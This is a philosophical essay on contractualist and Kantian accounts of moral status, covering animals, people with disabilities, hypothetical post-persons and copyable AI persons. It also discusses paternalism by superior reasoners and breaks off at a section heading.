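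Both ideas have led to theories that base morality on a social contract, a set of rules that people would agree to. *Contractarianism*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, uses "contractarianism" for theories in which self-interested people agree because doing so benefits them, and "contractualism" for theories in which people want to justify their conduct to one another.

### Reciprocity of benefit

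In a passage Korsgaard quotes from *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), David Hume imagines rational creatures living among us who are so much weaker than we are in body and mind that they can never "make us feel the effects of their resentment". Hume thinks we should treat them gently, out of humanity, but would owe them no justice. They would have to give up whatever we wanted and would keep their possessions only while we allowed it. He believes justice depends on being useful to everyone concerned, and the stronger side would have no use for it here. He adds that this is plainly our situation with animals.

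Annette Baier points out in *Hume on Resentment* that these creatures can obey us and can resent their position. They have no share in justice because they cannot act on their resentment. On Hume's view, then, reason protects a being only if that being also has some power, and ordinary adults would have no claim to justice from a superior reasoner that had nothing to fear from them.

Korsgaard objects that people could escape their duties by becoming powerful enough. Suppose a small group gets hold of the only weapon that can destroy several major cities and blackmails everyone else. The group no longer gains by cooperating, so on Hume's account it no longer owes anyone justice. Hume could reply that the group still has duties of humanity. But those duties leave the rest of us relying on the group's kindness, and most of us would think we had a right to more.

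The best-known modern theory of this kind is David Gauthier's, in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). Gauthier asks which rules self-interested people would accept if they all knew their own abilities and possessions. He treats the agreement as a bargain over the gains from cooperation, in which each person wants to concede no more than necessary. Suppose someone would get *a* without an agreement and could get at most *b* with one. If she accepts *c*, her relative concession is (*b* − *c*)/(*b* − *a*). Gauthier's rule is to choose the agreement that makes the largest relative concession as small as possible.

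For example, suppose that Clara can grow 4 sacks of grain alone and Dan can grow 6, but together they can grow 20. Cooperation adds 10 sacks, and each would like all 10, which would give Clara 14 at most. If they split the extra sacks equally, she gets 9, and her relative concession is (14 − 9)/(14 − 4) = 0.5. Dan gets 11 and also concedes 0.5. Any other split would make one of them concede more.

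Now suppose that Eve, who cannot work, lives nearby. The three of them together still grow 20 sacks. If Eve joined the bargain, Gauthier's rule would give each of them a third of the extra grain, or about 3.3 sacks. But Clara and Dan get 5 each if they leave her out, so they have no reason to let her in. Eve gets nothing, even though the rule is quite generous to anyone who takes part, because self-interest also determines who takes part.

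According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Gauthier revised his theory in 2013. His new rule maximises the smallest proportion of the possible gain that anyone receives. In this example it gives the same result, and it does not bring Eve into the bargain.

Eve is left out of the agreement because she has nothing the others want, however well she might negotiate. Her inability to sign a contract doesn't matter, since, as Eggers points out in *Applied ethics*, the agreement is purely hypothetical and nobody has to be able to consent to it expressly. She could be included if she were able to burn the others' crop, because a party who can threaten cooperation also has something to trade.

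Gauthier does try to stop people from profiting by threats. His proviso, as Lehning (1990) explains in *Right Constraints?*, forbids making others worse off than they would have been in one's absence, except to avoid becoming worse off oneself. Dan therefore may not steal Clara's grain to improve his bargaining position. But the proviso does not require anyone to make others better off. If Clara and Dan let Eve starve, she is no worse off than if they had never existed. It is also unclear why they should obey the proviso with Eve, since Gauthier defends it as a basis for trade and cooperation, and they expect neither from her. Gauthier accepts that animals and people with severe congenital disabilities fall outside a morality of this kind.

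Clara might want to protect people like Eve in case she herself has an accident and can no longer work. This is a good reason to insure against accidents, but she has no selfish reason to protect people born with a profound cognitive impairment, because she knows she was not born with one.

### Reciprocity of accountability

In Rawls's theory, the parties choose principles of justice behind a veil of ignorance, without knowing their own talents, wealth or plans. They cannot favour the strong, since they may turn out to be weak. Rawls thinks we owe justice to those who can give it in return. Giving it requires a sense of justice, which is the capacity to understand fair rules and to want to follow them. Eve can have a sense of justice without growing any grain. A newborn qualifies too, because Rawls counts the capacity even before it develops. He leaves open whether a being must have this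 capacity to be owed justice. He says that cruelty to animals is wrong, but his theory of justice does not explain why.

Rawls kept part of the idea of mutual benefit. Cook (2015) explains in *Liberalism, Contractarianism and the Problem of Exclusion* that Rawls thinks questions of justice arise among people who are "roughly equal in mind and might" and can gain by cooperating. Stark notes in *Contractarianism and cooperation* that this condition, which comes from Hume, is in tension with Rawls's Kantian view that being a person is enough to have claims to justice. Eve is a person, but she may be too dependent on others to meet Hume's condition.

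Scanlon's theory does not make protection depend on the ability to reciprocate. He holds that we should act on principles that nobody could reasonably reject if everyone wanted to find principles that others could accept too. A hermit could reasonably reject a principle that let passers-by burn down his hut to keep warm, even if he had nothing to trade and could not defend himself.

This seems much fairer than Gauthier's bargain, but it also explains less. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, contractualism starts from the equal moral status of persons. Gosepath (2015), in *On the (Re)Construction and Basic Concepts of the Morality of Equal Respect*, likewise admits that we cannot derive the dignity of persons from an agreement among them. If we have to justify ourselves to the hermit because he is already our equal, the agreement cannot make him our equal. We can then use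 contractualism to work out how to treat those who count, but we need some other argument to determine who they are.

Newborns and dogs cannot reject principles, so Scanlon's trustees would have to do it for them. In his 1982 paper *Contractualism and Utilitarianism*, he gives three conditions for owing a being justification:

- Things can go better or worse for it.
- Its good is similar enough to ours that we can compare its burdens with ours.
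- It has a point of view, so that there is something it is like to be that being.

A dog's trustee could reject a principle that let people kick dogs for fun, because the pain is a much greater burden than having to find another amusement.

Peter Carruthers objects to proposals of this kind in *Contractualism and Animals*, a chapter of his 1992 book. He asks why mountains and ancient buildings could not have representatives too if dogs can. Scanlon's conditions exclude these because they have no point of view. Carruthers also objects that we would appoint a representative for dogs only if we already thought that dogs deserved protection. He is right, but a contractualist who starts from the equal status of persons makes the same kind of assumption about persons. Scanlon later left open whether to include animals through trustees or to say that their pain gives us moral reasons outside the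 contract.

For Kant, people hold one another to account by making laws together. Korsgaard explains both promises and our general duties to one another this way. On Kant's view, every rational choice involves willing that people should treat rational beings as ends. All rational beings therefore jointly will this law, and any of them can appeal to it against the others. A dog cannot appeal to the law, because it neither wills the law nor is subject to it.

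Kant thinks nobody, however powerful, can legitimately claim rights without upholding the rights of others. On his view, the group with the weapon would still owe everyone justice. The table shows how the theories differ.

| Theory | What a being must be able to do | Whether it requires rough equality of power |
|---|---|---|
| Hume | Make others feel its resentment | Yes |
| Gauthier | Add to what others gain, or threaten to reduce it | Not exactly, but the weaker party needs something to offer |
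| Rawls | Develop a sense of justice | Yes, because he keeps Hume's condition |
| Scanlon | Assess reasons, or have a trustee who can | No |
| Kant | Make moral laws together with others | No |

### Carruthers's case for including all humans and no animals

In a later essay, *The Animals Issue*, Carruthers argues that the contract gives moral standing to every human and to no animal. He assumes that most animals have beliefs and desires and feel pain consciously. But he thinks they are not rational agents, because they cannot govern their behaviour by general rules, such as "Don't tell lies", or think about what would happen if most people followed a rule. Martians who could do this would have full standing.

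Carruthers does not allow the parties to appeal to moral beliefs, because morality is supposed to result from their agreement. Rawls's parties choose rules for their own benefit behind a veil of ignorance, but they know that they are rational agents, so they have no reason to give animals rights. Scanlon's parties know who they are, and some of them love animals. But Carruthers argues in *Contractualism and Animals* that if they could reject a rule just because they care about animals, other people could reject rules that permit clothes or sexual practices they dislike, and the parties would not agree on anything.

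The comparison is fair if the animal lover is complaining about her own distress, but she would probably say she objects to what happens to the dog. Carruthers excludes this objection as a moral belief the contract has not yet justified. Excluding it makes it hard for the contract to produce any other result, so Norcross argues that all the well-known versions of social contract theory beg the question against animals.

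Newborns are not rational agents either, so Carruthers needs a separate reason to include them. He rejects the argument that we would all want protection in case we become senile. He says that some people would rather die, and that someone with severe dementia may no longer be the same person who wanted the protection. He relies on two other arguments.

The argument from social stability is that rules must be ones people can live with. Most people care about their children and elderly parents as much as they care about anything, including morality. If the state could take organs from senile people or use infants in painful experiments, and then compensate their families, the families would resist with violence. Protecting infants as if they were valuable property would not prevent this. Suppose I will be trapped in a mine for five days unless I destroy your Mercedes, which blocks the only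 exit. You would accept that I could destroy the car, but no parent would accept the destruction of a child for that reason.

According to the slippery slope argument, no sharp line separates an infant from an adult, or someone who thinks slowly from someone with a severe impairment. Most people are not moral theorists, and if rights depended on rational agency, some would start to deny rights to anyone they considered stupid or deviant. The line between humans and other animals is much clearer, so Carruthers thinks we can deny rights to animals without this danger.

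He says neither argument helps animals. Strong attachment to pets may not be universal, and it rarely goes as deep as attachment to relatives. If the authorities ordered someone to have a dangerous dog put down, it would be unreasonable for her to take up arms.

The stability argument is weakest for humans whom nobody loves. An abandoned infant has no relatives who would riot, so its protection depends mainly on the slippery slope. But people can draw a line in a gradual process and keep to it. Carruthers himself thinks we could safely permit early abortions, because people do not naturally respond to an early fetus as they do to a baby. Some societies have killed or abandoned certain newborns while caring tenderly for the rest. Carruthers replies that these societies relied on religious tradition or were close to starvation, and that a similar rule would be disastrous for us. He may be right,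 but then the newborn's rights depend on whether denying them would be disastrous for the adults around it.

Carruthers answers that newborns do not have second-class standing, because the rules give them the same basic rights as everyone else, whatever the reason. But if concern for human peace can justify real rights for newborns, it could do the same for animals. If letting people torture animals made them violent towards one another everywhere, and only giving animals rights would prevent this, the parties would have a reason to give animals rights. Carruthers's conclusion that no animals have standing therefore relies on a claim about human psychology as well as on the nature of the contract.

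Carruthers's own example of an astronaut shows the difficulty. Astrid leaves Earth forever in a private rocket, with no radio, and takes along her senile grandfather and a cat. She gets bored and uses both as dartboards. Carruthers can say that she violates her grandfather's rights, but the reasons for those rights concern social peace on Earth, which she can no longer disturb. He says that her treatment of the cat is wrong because it shows a cruel character, and that cruelty is a vice because cruel people are likely to hurt other humans. This account is close to Kant's indirect duties. Its verdicts also vary with culture, since Carruthers thinks that someone from a society without pets could strangle a dog slowly to improve the meat without being cruel. A simpler explanation is that Astrid wrongs both her grandfather and the cat because she hurts them badly for fun.

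### Repairing the contract

Mark Rowlands argues in *Animal Rights* (1998) for a thicker veil of ignorance than Rawls's. Rawls hides the parties' talents and social position from them because nobody deserves to be born clever or rich. Rowlands points out that nobody deserves to be born rational or human either. He concludes that the parties should not know whether they will be rational adults, hens or adults with profound impairments. They must be rational while choosing the rules, but they need not assume they will be rational afterwards.

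Tom Regan had earlier suggested hiding the parties' species from them. Carruthers replies that the veil should hide only what people widely agree is morally irrelevant, and most people think that species matters. But a slave society might agree just as widely that race matters. Rowlands has the better argument here, because his reason for hiding a trait does not depend on how widely people agree. Carruthers also replies that contractualism sees moral rules as something humans construct in order to live together, and that hiding species would take away this explanation of where morality comes from. He is right about that, because the parties would protect anything they might turn out to be, provided that things could go badly for it, even if it could give nothing back. If they guarded against the worst position, as Rawls's parties do, they might also worry more about caged hens than about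 the poorest humans.

Others still require reciprocity but ask less of participants. Anita Silvers and Leslie Francis, in *Justice through Trust* (2005), propose thinking of cooperation as a matter of trust rather than bargaining. Trust does not require equal power, since a patient can trust a surgeon who knows far more than she does and could easily harm her. People with disabilities can therefore help to create a society in which people trust one another. This account describes most human relationships more realistically than Gauthier's does. However, it does not explain why someone who could betray a weaker person without consequences should not, unless the weaker person already matters.

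Christie Hartley (2009) argues in *Justice for the Disabled* that contributions to society need not be economic. Someone who can recognise and respond to other people can contribute to relationships of mutual respect, even if she will never hold a job. Cook similarly suggests that contractualism should include as equals those with whom we can share goals in the relevant way, even if they cannot make rational agreements. He prefers this to giving them a separate and lesser status.

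These proposals cover many people whom Gauthier would exclude, including Kittay's daughter Sesha, whose relationships with her family and carers are a good example of what Hartley has in mind. They leave out anyone too impaired to respond to others at all. They also make it harder to exclude dogs, which trust their owners, respond to them and arguably share goals with them when herding sheep. Requiring more demanding kinds of trust or sharing would exclude some humans as well as dogs.

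### Making a law and having its protection

In *Frontiers of Justice* (2006), Martha Nussbaum argues that social contract theories confuse who makes the principles of justice with whom the principles are for. Because the parties to the contract choose principles for themselves, the principles leave out anyone who could not be a party. Rawls, for example, postpones considering the needs of people with severe disabilities until after the parties have chosen the basic principles. Nussbaum would start with what each human or animal needs to live a dignified life of its own kind, whether or not anyone else gains by providing it.

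Nussbaum is right that the two questions are separate. Gosepath says that we must be able to justify moral norms to everyone they apply to. A rule about how to slaughter pigs applies to farmers because it tells them what to do. But the pigs are the ones killed, and it is not obvious that only the farmers should have a claim to a good justification. Still, separating the questions does not establish that pigs have such a claim, and Nussbaum needs her view about dignified lives to show that they do.

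Korsgaard makes a similar distinction within Kant's theory, in her 2012 paper and in chapter 7 of *Fellow Creatures*. Kant thinks we have duties only to those who can bind us by their will. But he also thinks all moral obligation comes from a rational being's power to make laws for itself. Korsgaard concludes that even another adult can bind me only because I will the law that I should respect her choices. If I am also committed to treating every being with interests as an end, a dog can bind me too, through its nature as the kind of being the law protects rather than through its will.

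A Kantian could answer that I then owe the duty to myself, since I made the law. But I also made the law that protects other adults, and if that does not turn my duties to them into duties to myself, it does not turn my duties to the dog into duties to myself either. The Kantian could add that other adults also make the law, while dogs do not. This is a real difference, since a friend can release me from a promise or forgive me for breaking it, and a dog can do neither. But I can have a claim on people without being able to release them from their duties. A newborn cannot release anyone from a duty, and we still wrong her if we torture her. Reciprocity therefore seems necessary for promises and contracts, but not for protection against harm. So Korsgaard still needs her earlier argument that we are committed to treating animals as ends, and that argument needs a further premise.

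She also points out that Kant and Hume draw opposite conclusions from great inequality of power. Hume thinks that justice does not apply where one side has absolute command. Kant thinks it is wrong for anyone to live at another's mercy, even if the stronger party is kind, and that this is why we must set up a legal system with enforceable rights. Humans have this kind of power over animals, mainly because we can organise and they cannot. A bull could easily kill a farmer but can do little against slaughterhouses, police and property law.

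Korsgaard suggests that animals have the freedom Kant's theory of rights protects, if it is simply the freedom to use one's own body to make a decent life where one finds oneself. This would answer the objection that a theory protecting freedom excludes animals. She draws on Kant's justification of our use of the earth. Before there is any property, he says, people have a right to be wherever nature or chance has placed them, because they did not choose to be there. Animals did not choose where they were placed either, and they also have to use the earth to live.

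This idea of freedom is much broader than Kant's, which includes choosing one's own way of life, and a Kantian could reasonably reject it. But the Kantian would then be objecting that animals lack the freedom that rights protect, and their weakness would be irrelevant. An ordinary adult has that freedom, and being too weak to resist would only make their need for rights more urgent.

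## Whether any being could have a higher moral status than persons

Even if our rights do not depend on having power or anything to trade, they might be weaker than those of some other being. Philosophers usually discuss this possibility in terms of post-persons, imagined beings whose capacities exceed ours as much as ours exceed those of animals. Most of the debate is about humans enhanced by genetic or other technology, but it applies to a superior reasoner of any origin. If post-persons had a higher moral status than ours, they might have the right to treat us in some of the ways we think we may treat animals.

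### Accountability as the only threshold

Allen Buchanan started the debate in *Moral Status and Human Enhancement* (2009). He thinks a being is a person if it can be accountable for reasons, meaning that it can give others reasons for what it does and respond to theirs. If a man parks across his neighbour's drive, she can explain the problem and expect him to move the car, but she can't do this with a dog that has fallen asleep there.

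On the view Buchanan favours, everyone with this capacity has the same moral status, however well or badly they use it. The capacity resembles Rawls's range property in this respect. Animals have some status too, but we may sacrifice a rat for a large enough benefit, whereas persons are inviolable.

Buchanan then asks what would happen if technology greatly improved someone's practical reason. Agar (2013) reports his answer in *Why is it possible to enhance moral status and why doing so is wrong?* The result would presumably be an enhanced person, not a new kind of being with a higher status. Ordinary people already differ in how well they reason, and we do not rank them for it. Buchanan admits that a higher threshold could exist even though he cannot imagine one, but he finds the idea unconvincing until somebody describes it.

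### The debate of 2145

The philosopher David DeGrazia replied in 2012 with a story set in 2145. Careful genetic modification has produced a large population of post-persons, who live alongside ordinary humans. They typically learn ten to twelve languages. They remember their early childhood clearly and can easily tell how it inclines them to think and act. They are impartial whenever morality requires it, and they judge as well in an emergency as when they have time to think. Weakness of will, such as having a third drink against one's better judgement, is so rare among them that they treat it as a psychological disorder and might see a doctor for it.

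The post-persons regard themselves as reliable moral agents and ordinary humans as haphazard ones. They disagree about what this implies for moral status, and DeGrazia describes four positions:

| Position | Who is nearly inviolable | How the others count |
|---|---|---|
| Three levels | Post-persons | Ordinary persons count equally when post-persons add up benefits and harms, and animals count somewhat less |
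| Two levels, with post-persons on top | Post-persons | Ordinary persons and animals have the same status |
| Two levels, with all persons on top | Post-persons and ordinary persons | Animals have a lower status |
| One level | No group has a special status | All sentient beings count equally |

DeGrazia is unsure which position is right, but he claims that post-persons would have about as much justification for ranking themselves above us as we have for ranking ourselves above animals.

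A natural objection is that post-persons and ordinary persons can both be accountable, while dogs cannot. DeGrazia answers that accountability also comes in degrees. We expect a trained dog to come when called and not to bite our friends, and a small child not to hit other children, although neither is a moral agent for most purposes. If the dog ranks below us because it is much less accountable than we are, post-persons can say the same about us. On DeGrazia's view, a large enough difference of degree amounts to a difference in kind. Anyone who ranks persons above animals should therefore accept a level above persons or reject levels of moral status altogether.

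### Buchanan's reply

Buchanan answered that the beings in the story would be more admirable than us but would not have a higher status. We already make this distinction among people. A nurse who devotes her life to the poor is more admirable than a petty thief, but it is just as wrong to kill the thief for his organs.

He also denies that dogs are even slightly accountable for reasons. This seems right, because a dog that stays off the sofa has usually just learned the consequences of getting on it. Small children are a harder case. A three-year-old who has hit her brother can sometimes see the point of "How would you like it?", and she sees it more often as she grows. In *Challenges to Human Equality*, McMahan (2008) stresses that our capacities develop gradually, so it is implausible that each of us suddenly became everyone else's equal at some moment in childhood. Buchanan accepts that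 there may be borderline cases. But if a child can cross a difference in kind by small steps, DeGrazia can ask why further steps could not lead across another.

Buchanan's best answer is that the capacity to respond to reasons changes how we may treat a being. We have to reason with it instead of manipulating it, we need a special justification for coercing it, and we may hold it responsible for what it does. He finds it hard to see how having more of the same capacity could matter as much. Suppose a post-person wants one of your kidneys, and she can weigh a thousand considerations in the time you need for one. Her speed would make her hard to beat in an argument, but she could still reason with you, because you can understand what she wants, refuse and tell her why.

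He adds that DeGrazia faces a dilemma. If every difference in accountability affects status, ordinary adults must also differ in status, which hardly anyone accepts. If only some differences do, DeGrazia must say where the higher threshold lies.

Agar offers a way to avoid the first half of the dilemma, using Thomas Douglas's distinction between strong and weak thresholds. Above a strong threshold, no improvement in someone's capacities affects her status. Above a weak threshold, moderate improvements make no difference, but much larger ones might. A Spanish school may put students of somewhat different ability in the same intermediate class and still have an advanced class. Similarly, all ordinary adults could be equals even if post-persons ranked above them.

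This makes DeGrazia's position consistent, but it does not show where the higher threshold lies. A language school separates its levels where students become ready for different lessons, and DeGrazia needs a comparable reason to draw a line between reliable and haphazard agents. The greater responsibility we give to reliable people does not supply that reason, because we can trust a careful surgeon with more decisions than a careless one without thinking it worse to kill the careful one.

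### Whether respect for persons requires a higher rank

Terrill (2021), in *How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Respect Post-Persons*, goes further than DeGrazia, claiming that people who base moral status on respect for persons are committed to ranking post-persons above us. He agrees with Buchanan that nothing is higher than full moral status. But he argues that if post-persons existed, their capacities would be the sophisticated ones and ours merely rudimentary. Post-persons would then have full status, and we would drop to the partial status that animals have now. Treating them as our equals would be like treating a brilliant mathematician as if she did not know basic arithmetic.

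Terrill defines post-persons as having a higher status than ours, which seems to assume what he wants to show. He replies in a footnote that his point is about what people who hold the respect-based view value, and that if they value sophisticated capacities, they must value the lives of post-persons more. But Buchanan values having the ability to respond to reasons at all, and denies that having more of it gives a being more worth.

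It is also a mistake to conclude that persons' rationality is rudimentary just because it would be rudimentary compared with that of post-persons. If an Olympic swimming team moves to a village, the villagers who can swim may look clumsy by comparison, but they can still swim. Likewise, the arrival of post-persons would not remove anyone's ability to give and respond to reasons. A mathematician could fairly complain if we ignored her ability when choosing someone to check a proof, but not if we gave her the same right to life as everyone else.

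### Capacities that humans lack

Post-persons might have a higher moral status than persons because they have more of a capacity that persons already have, or because they have a new one. Eric Schwitzgebel, in *Superhuman Moral Standing*, calls these the quantitative and qualitative routes. DeGrazia's post-persons take the quantitative route. Schwitzgebel thinks this route is difficult, because we do not usually give people more consideration for having stronger feelings or reasoning better. Most theories can instead hold that any being above a certain level has full status.

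He illustrates the qualitative route with a sea turtle, which may feel pleasure and pain but cannot consider ethical norms. Humans can do both, but there may be a further capacity as far beyond us as ethics is beyond the turtle. If moral status depends on only one thing, such as practical reason, we can deny that any other capacity would raise it. But someone who thinks that both sentience and practical reason matter has no clear reason to assume that humans have everything that matters.

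McMahan suspects that Buchanan is right about the quantitative route. But he thinks that capacities such as self-consciousness and acting for reasons emerged when evolution improved and combined simpler capacities that animals already had. Further enhancement might therefore produce something new as well. He suggests two possibilities:

- Post-persons might have free will of a kind that we lack. Many people think that humans differ from animals because our choices are free in a strong sense, so that earlier causes do not settle them. They may be right that this freedom matters and wrong that we have it.
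- Post-persons might directly experience other people's mental states while also reflecting on them from their own point of view. This could make them better moral agents than empathy makes us.

The free-will case is particularly uncomfortable for Kantians, because Kant thinks autonomy requires a strong kind of freedom. But it does not really describe a higher threshold. If this freedom gives a being dignity and we lack it, we are below the threshold we thought we had passed. If we have dignity without it, there must be some other reason to rank post-persons above us. The second case is closer to a new kind of capacity, though its moral importance is unclear. A doctor who could feel her patients' pain might treat them better, but killing her does not seem worse than killing one of the patients.

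Still, McMahan finds it suspicious that a single threshold should put all humans and post-persons on one side and all animals on the other. He calls this "too congenial to be true". This is a good reason to examine the arguments for the threshold carefully, but a convenient view can still be correct.

Agar argues that we find a higher threshold hard to describe because of what understanding it would involve. If a status depends on a way of reasoning, then anyone who fully understood that way of reasoning could reason that way, at least slowly and with mistakes, and would already have the status. He compares this to Gödel's incompleteness theorem, a result about the limits of formal proof. Someone who understands the theorem can reproduce the main steps of its proof with pencil and paper. We would therefore expect to be unable to describe a higher status even if one exists.

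Agar recognises that this only answers an objection. His positive argument is inductive. Rocks have no moral status, sentient animals have some, and persons have more. Practical reason, like mathematics, can improve without limit, unlike knowledge of English, which is complete once someone knows all of it. Agar thinks that if there are three levels in the small part of the range we know, there are probably others in the endless part above us. He compares this to inferring from intelligent life on Earth that there is intelligent life on other planets, but says his argument is stronger because it starts from three cases instead of one.

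But a series of steps can end even if the capacity behind them keeps growing. In decisions about medical treatment, a toddler has no say, an older child has some, and a competent adult can refuse. A professor of surgery knows far more about medicine than most adults, but has no stronger right to refuse an operation than a bus driver does. We know this because we know what the right is for, and counting the earlier steps would have misled us. Agar's three levels also depend on persons ranking above other sentient beings, so someone who thinks all sentient beings are equal would not be persuaded by the argument.

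Agar adds that we should defer to sincere post-persons about whether a higher status exists, just as weaker mathematicians accept from stronger ones that 0.999… equals 1. This is reasonable if post-persons are better judges of moral questions, but we do not know what they would say. They would also have a stake in the answer, which mathematicians normally do not have.

### One being or a hundred

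Schwitzgebel's third route requires no superior capacity. AI persons, if there ever are any, might divide, merge and make partly independent copies of themselves. He imagines a "fission-fusion monster" that can split into a hundred copies at will and later merge some or all of them. If every person counts equally, we need to know whether this being counts as one person, a hundred or something in between, and there may be no definite answer.

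This is a serious problem for elections, since the monster could split into copies the day before the vote and merge the day after. It could also affect whom we should rescue if we can save either the monster or several humans. It threatens inviolability less, because if nobody may kill one person to save a hundred ordinary people, nobody may kill one to save a hundred copies either. The monster could claim more than its share of votes or medicine without having a stronger right than anyone else not to be used.

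### What ordinary persons could lose

McMahan argues that inviolability comes in degrees, because almost no one thinks it is absolute. Suppose that torture were wrong whatever the consequences. The mildest act that counts as torture would then be wrong even if it prevented a catastrophe, while a very slightly milder act might be permissible for the same purpose. McMahan finds this arbitrary. He concludes that everyone is violable to some extent, and that individuals differ in how much it takes to justify sacrificing them.

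He asks us to suppose that we may kill one innocent person if nothing else would save about a thousand others from murder. He finds it plausible that we could kill the same person to save only 950 post-persons, or even 900. But we might need to save 1,100 ordinary people, or 2,000, before we could kill one innocent post-person.

These numbers alone do not show a difference in status. McMahan also supposes that post-persons live longer and have a much greater capacity for well-being. Each would therefore lose more by dying, which could explain both results even if everyone had the same status. A better test would compare an ordinary person with a post-person who had equally little time left and equally little to enjoy in it. It is much less obvious that killing the post-person would then be worse.

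Agar thinks ordinary persons could lose much more than this. He distinguishes supreme emergencies, in which a sacrifice prevents great harm, from supreme opportunities, in which it brings great benefits. We let researchers kill monkeys in medical experiments, but not people, however useful the results might be. Agar considers whether people have this protection because of something about themselves, such as their practical reason, or because nobody ranks above them. If it depends on rank, people would lose it when post-persons arrived.

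Agar favours the second explanation because it fits how we treat plants and animals. We feed carrots to rabbits and experiment on monkeys, so it seems that beings of lower status may be used to benefit those above them. But the first explanation fits these cases equally well, because neither carrots nor monkeys have practical reason. It is also more plausible. If a surgeon may not kill you for an experiment today, it would be very strange if she could do so tomorrow because a more impressive being had been born on the other side of the world.

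Agar concludes that we should not risk creating post-persons. He doubts that we would get enough in return, and compares us to monkeys used to develop treatments for Parkinson's disease, which do not receive those treatments before human patients do. He also thinks we have no duty to create beings whose needs would take priority over ours. A moderate chance of such a large loss may be enough to support his conclusion, even if we are not certain that a higher status is possible. But anyone who finds the inductive argument weak will think the chance is smaller.

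Douglas (2013), in *Human enhancement and supra-personal moral status*, is less worried about the loss, although he thinks Buchanan's defence of human equality fails. He argues that post-persons might make us less immune to permissible harm without making the overall distribution of immunity worse, since our position is only part of that distribution. Buchanan similarly suggests, in his reply to DeGrazia, that if post-persons really deserved a higher status, we might lose only privileges that we no longer deserved.

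Buchanan also thinks that beings as good as the ones in DeGrazia's story might solve many of our problems, and would not exploit us. Fabiano (2024), in *Persons vs. supra-persons and the undermining of individual interests*, warns that our treatment of animals gives us no reason to expect beings to behave this well just because they have a higher status. He adds that we have reasons to avoid a future that is worse for us, even if it would be impartially better. He is right to distinguish status from good behaviour. But DeGrazia stipulates that his post-persons are morally better than us, so the comparison with how humans treat animals is less worrying in their case.

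Terrill proposes strengthening the protections for beings of partial status now, in case we turn out to be among them. He relies on the philosopher Mary Anne Warren's principle that forbids killing or hurting sentient beings unless there is no other feasible way to achieve the goals of beings with a higher status. This would help many animals, but it would not protect an ordinary adult who was the only possible source of something that post-persons wanted.

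A few writers think that enhancement could reduce a being's status. *Weak transhumanism* mentions J. Gray's argument for this view, which is that radically enhanced beings would be less vulnerable than us. Less vulnerable beings may well need less help, but this does not show that they matter less. A healthy woman has a weaker claim to a hospital bed than a sick one, but the same claim not to be murdered.

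### Equal standing for all sentient beings

DeGrazia is tentatively inclined to reject levels of moral status. On his alternative, all sentient beings have equal status, and we should treat them differently only when their interests, capacities or circumstances differ. Sebo defends a similar equality. Equal status explains why cruelty to a horse wrongs the horse, and it extends to newborns and profoundly impaired adults who are sentient. It also means that post-persons would not outrank us.

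DeGrazia tests this view with a sinking lifeboat that holds four people and a dog. They will all drown unless one of them goes overboard, and nearly everyone would choose to sacrifice the dog. Like Kagan's unitarian opponents, he explains this choice by how much each would lose by dying.

But this explanation would also apply to us. If four post-persons and one human were in the lifeboat, and the post-persons could look forward to centuries of richer life, the human should presumably go overboard. Douglas made this point in a reply to DeGrazia. Post-persons could have stronger claims than ours either because their interests count for more or because they have more and stronger interests. Equal status rules out only the first reason. A hospital that considered us the equals of post-persons might still refuse us basic treatment in order to give them a sophisticated one, and our equal status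 would then make little difference to us.

The more serious problem is that if persons and rats have equal status, and persons are inviolable, rats seem to be inviolable too. It would then be wrong to kill even one rat in an experiment that would save thousands of children. If rats are not inviolable, persons seem not to be either, and they lose the main protection that Kantians want for them. DeGrazia could answer that persons have a special claim against being sacrificed because they are autonomous, and that this is a difference in capacities, not in status. He treats respect for people's decisions this way. But if one being has a claim against being sacrificed and another does not, the two differ greatly in how they count morally, and it hardly matters whether we call this a difference in status.

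Douglas also objects to favouring the view because it implies that post-persons could not outrank us. Our wanting this to be true is not evidence that it is. DeGrazia himself says that a good account of status should avoid self-serving bias, and accepting his account for this reason looks like an example of such bias.

### The premises each side needs

Buchanan can accept borderline cases and admit that he may have overlooked some higher threshold, but he must hold that being able to respond to reasons makes a moral difference that no increase in that ability could match. DeGrazia's parallel between post-persons and us depends on denying this. If accountability matters because it allows us to reason with a being at all, then we differ from dogs in a way that post-persons do not differ from us. DeGrazia's alternative depends on the separate claim that we can explain every justified difference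 in treatment without appealing to status.

Agar's argument, by contrast, works only if the known levels of status are good evidence about unknown ones. McMahan's appeal to new capacities and Schwitzgebel's qualitative route work only if status can have more than one basis. Many people who want to protect dogs and newborns already believe it can, because they think sentience matters as well as reason. A Kantian who accepts only reason as a basis can rule out new ones more easily, but leaves dogs and newborns with little protection.

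Even if moral status has several bases, a new one would not necessarily weaken our protection. On Korsgaard's account, we owe an adult respect for her choices, but this does not make her good count for more than a dog's. Similarly, a capacity that only post-persons had might create duties to them that nobody has to us, such as a duty not to interfere with some activity we could not understand. Anyone arguing that post-persons may permissibly sacrifice us for their own benefit would also have to explain why the new capacity cancels the reasons post-persons already have not to use us.

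## Consent and paternalism between unequal reasoners

A superior reasoner might run our lives for our benefit, even if it would never sacrifice us for its own. It could choose our meals, jobs and friends, perhaps better than we do. This would be paternalism, which means interfering with someone's choices for her own good. Most adults would hate to live this way, but the rule against using people merely as means does not obviously forbid it, since the superior reasoner would be acting for our sake.

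For Korsgaard, treating people as ends in themselves can mean respecting their good or respecting their choices. A being that respected only our good would treat us as a careful owner treats a dog. To be safe from paternalism, we also need others to respect our choices. We already withhold some of that second kind of respect from children, although we think they are ends in themselves.

### What parents owe their children

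In the *Doctrine of Right*, the first part of *The Metaphysics of Morals*, Kant says that children have a right from birth to their parents' care, and that the parents' authority comes from their duty to provide it. They may manage and educate a child as long as she cannot make proper use of her body and her understanding. Once she can support herself, they lose the right to command her. They can expect gratitude for her upbringing, but they may not charge her for it.

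This explains why a four-year-old's refusal of a vaccination does not bind her parents as an adult's refusal would bind a nurse. Her parents have to look after her interests until she can do so herself, and they would neglect that duty if they let her refusal decide the matter. Her refusal still gives them a reason to comfort her and explain what the injection is for.

Kant admits that parents' right over a child resembles ownership in one respect, because they may bring a runaway back against her will. But unlike owners, they may not sell or abandon her, and their authority is for her benefit. A father is managing his son when he sends him to bed early, but he would be using the boy if he sent him to work in a mine to pay for the father's drinking.

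Whether a child passes Kant's test for the end of guardianship depends partly on the society. A boy of fourteen might be able to support himself in a farming village, but in a modern city he would probably need several more years of education, even if he understood just as much.

### Kant's objection to paternal government

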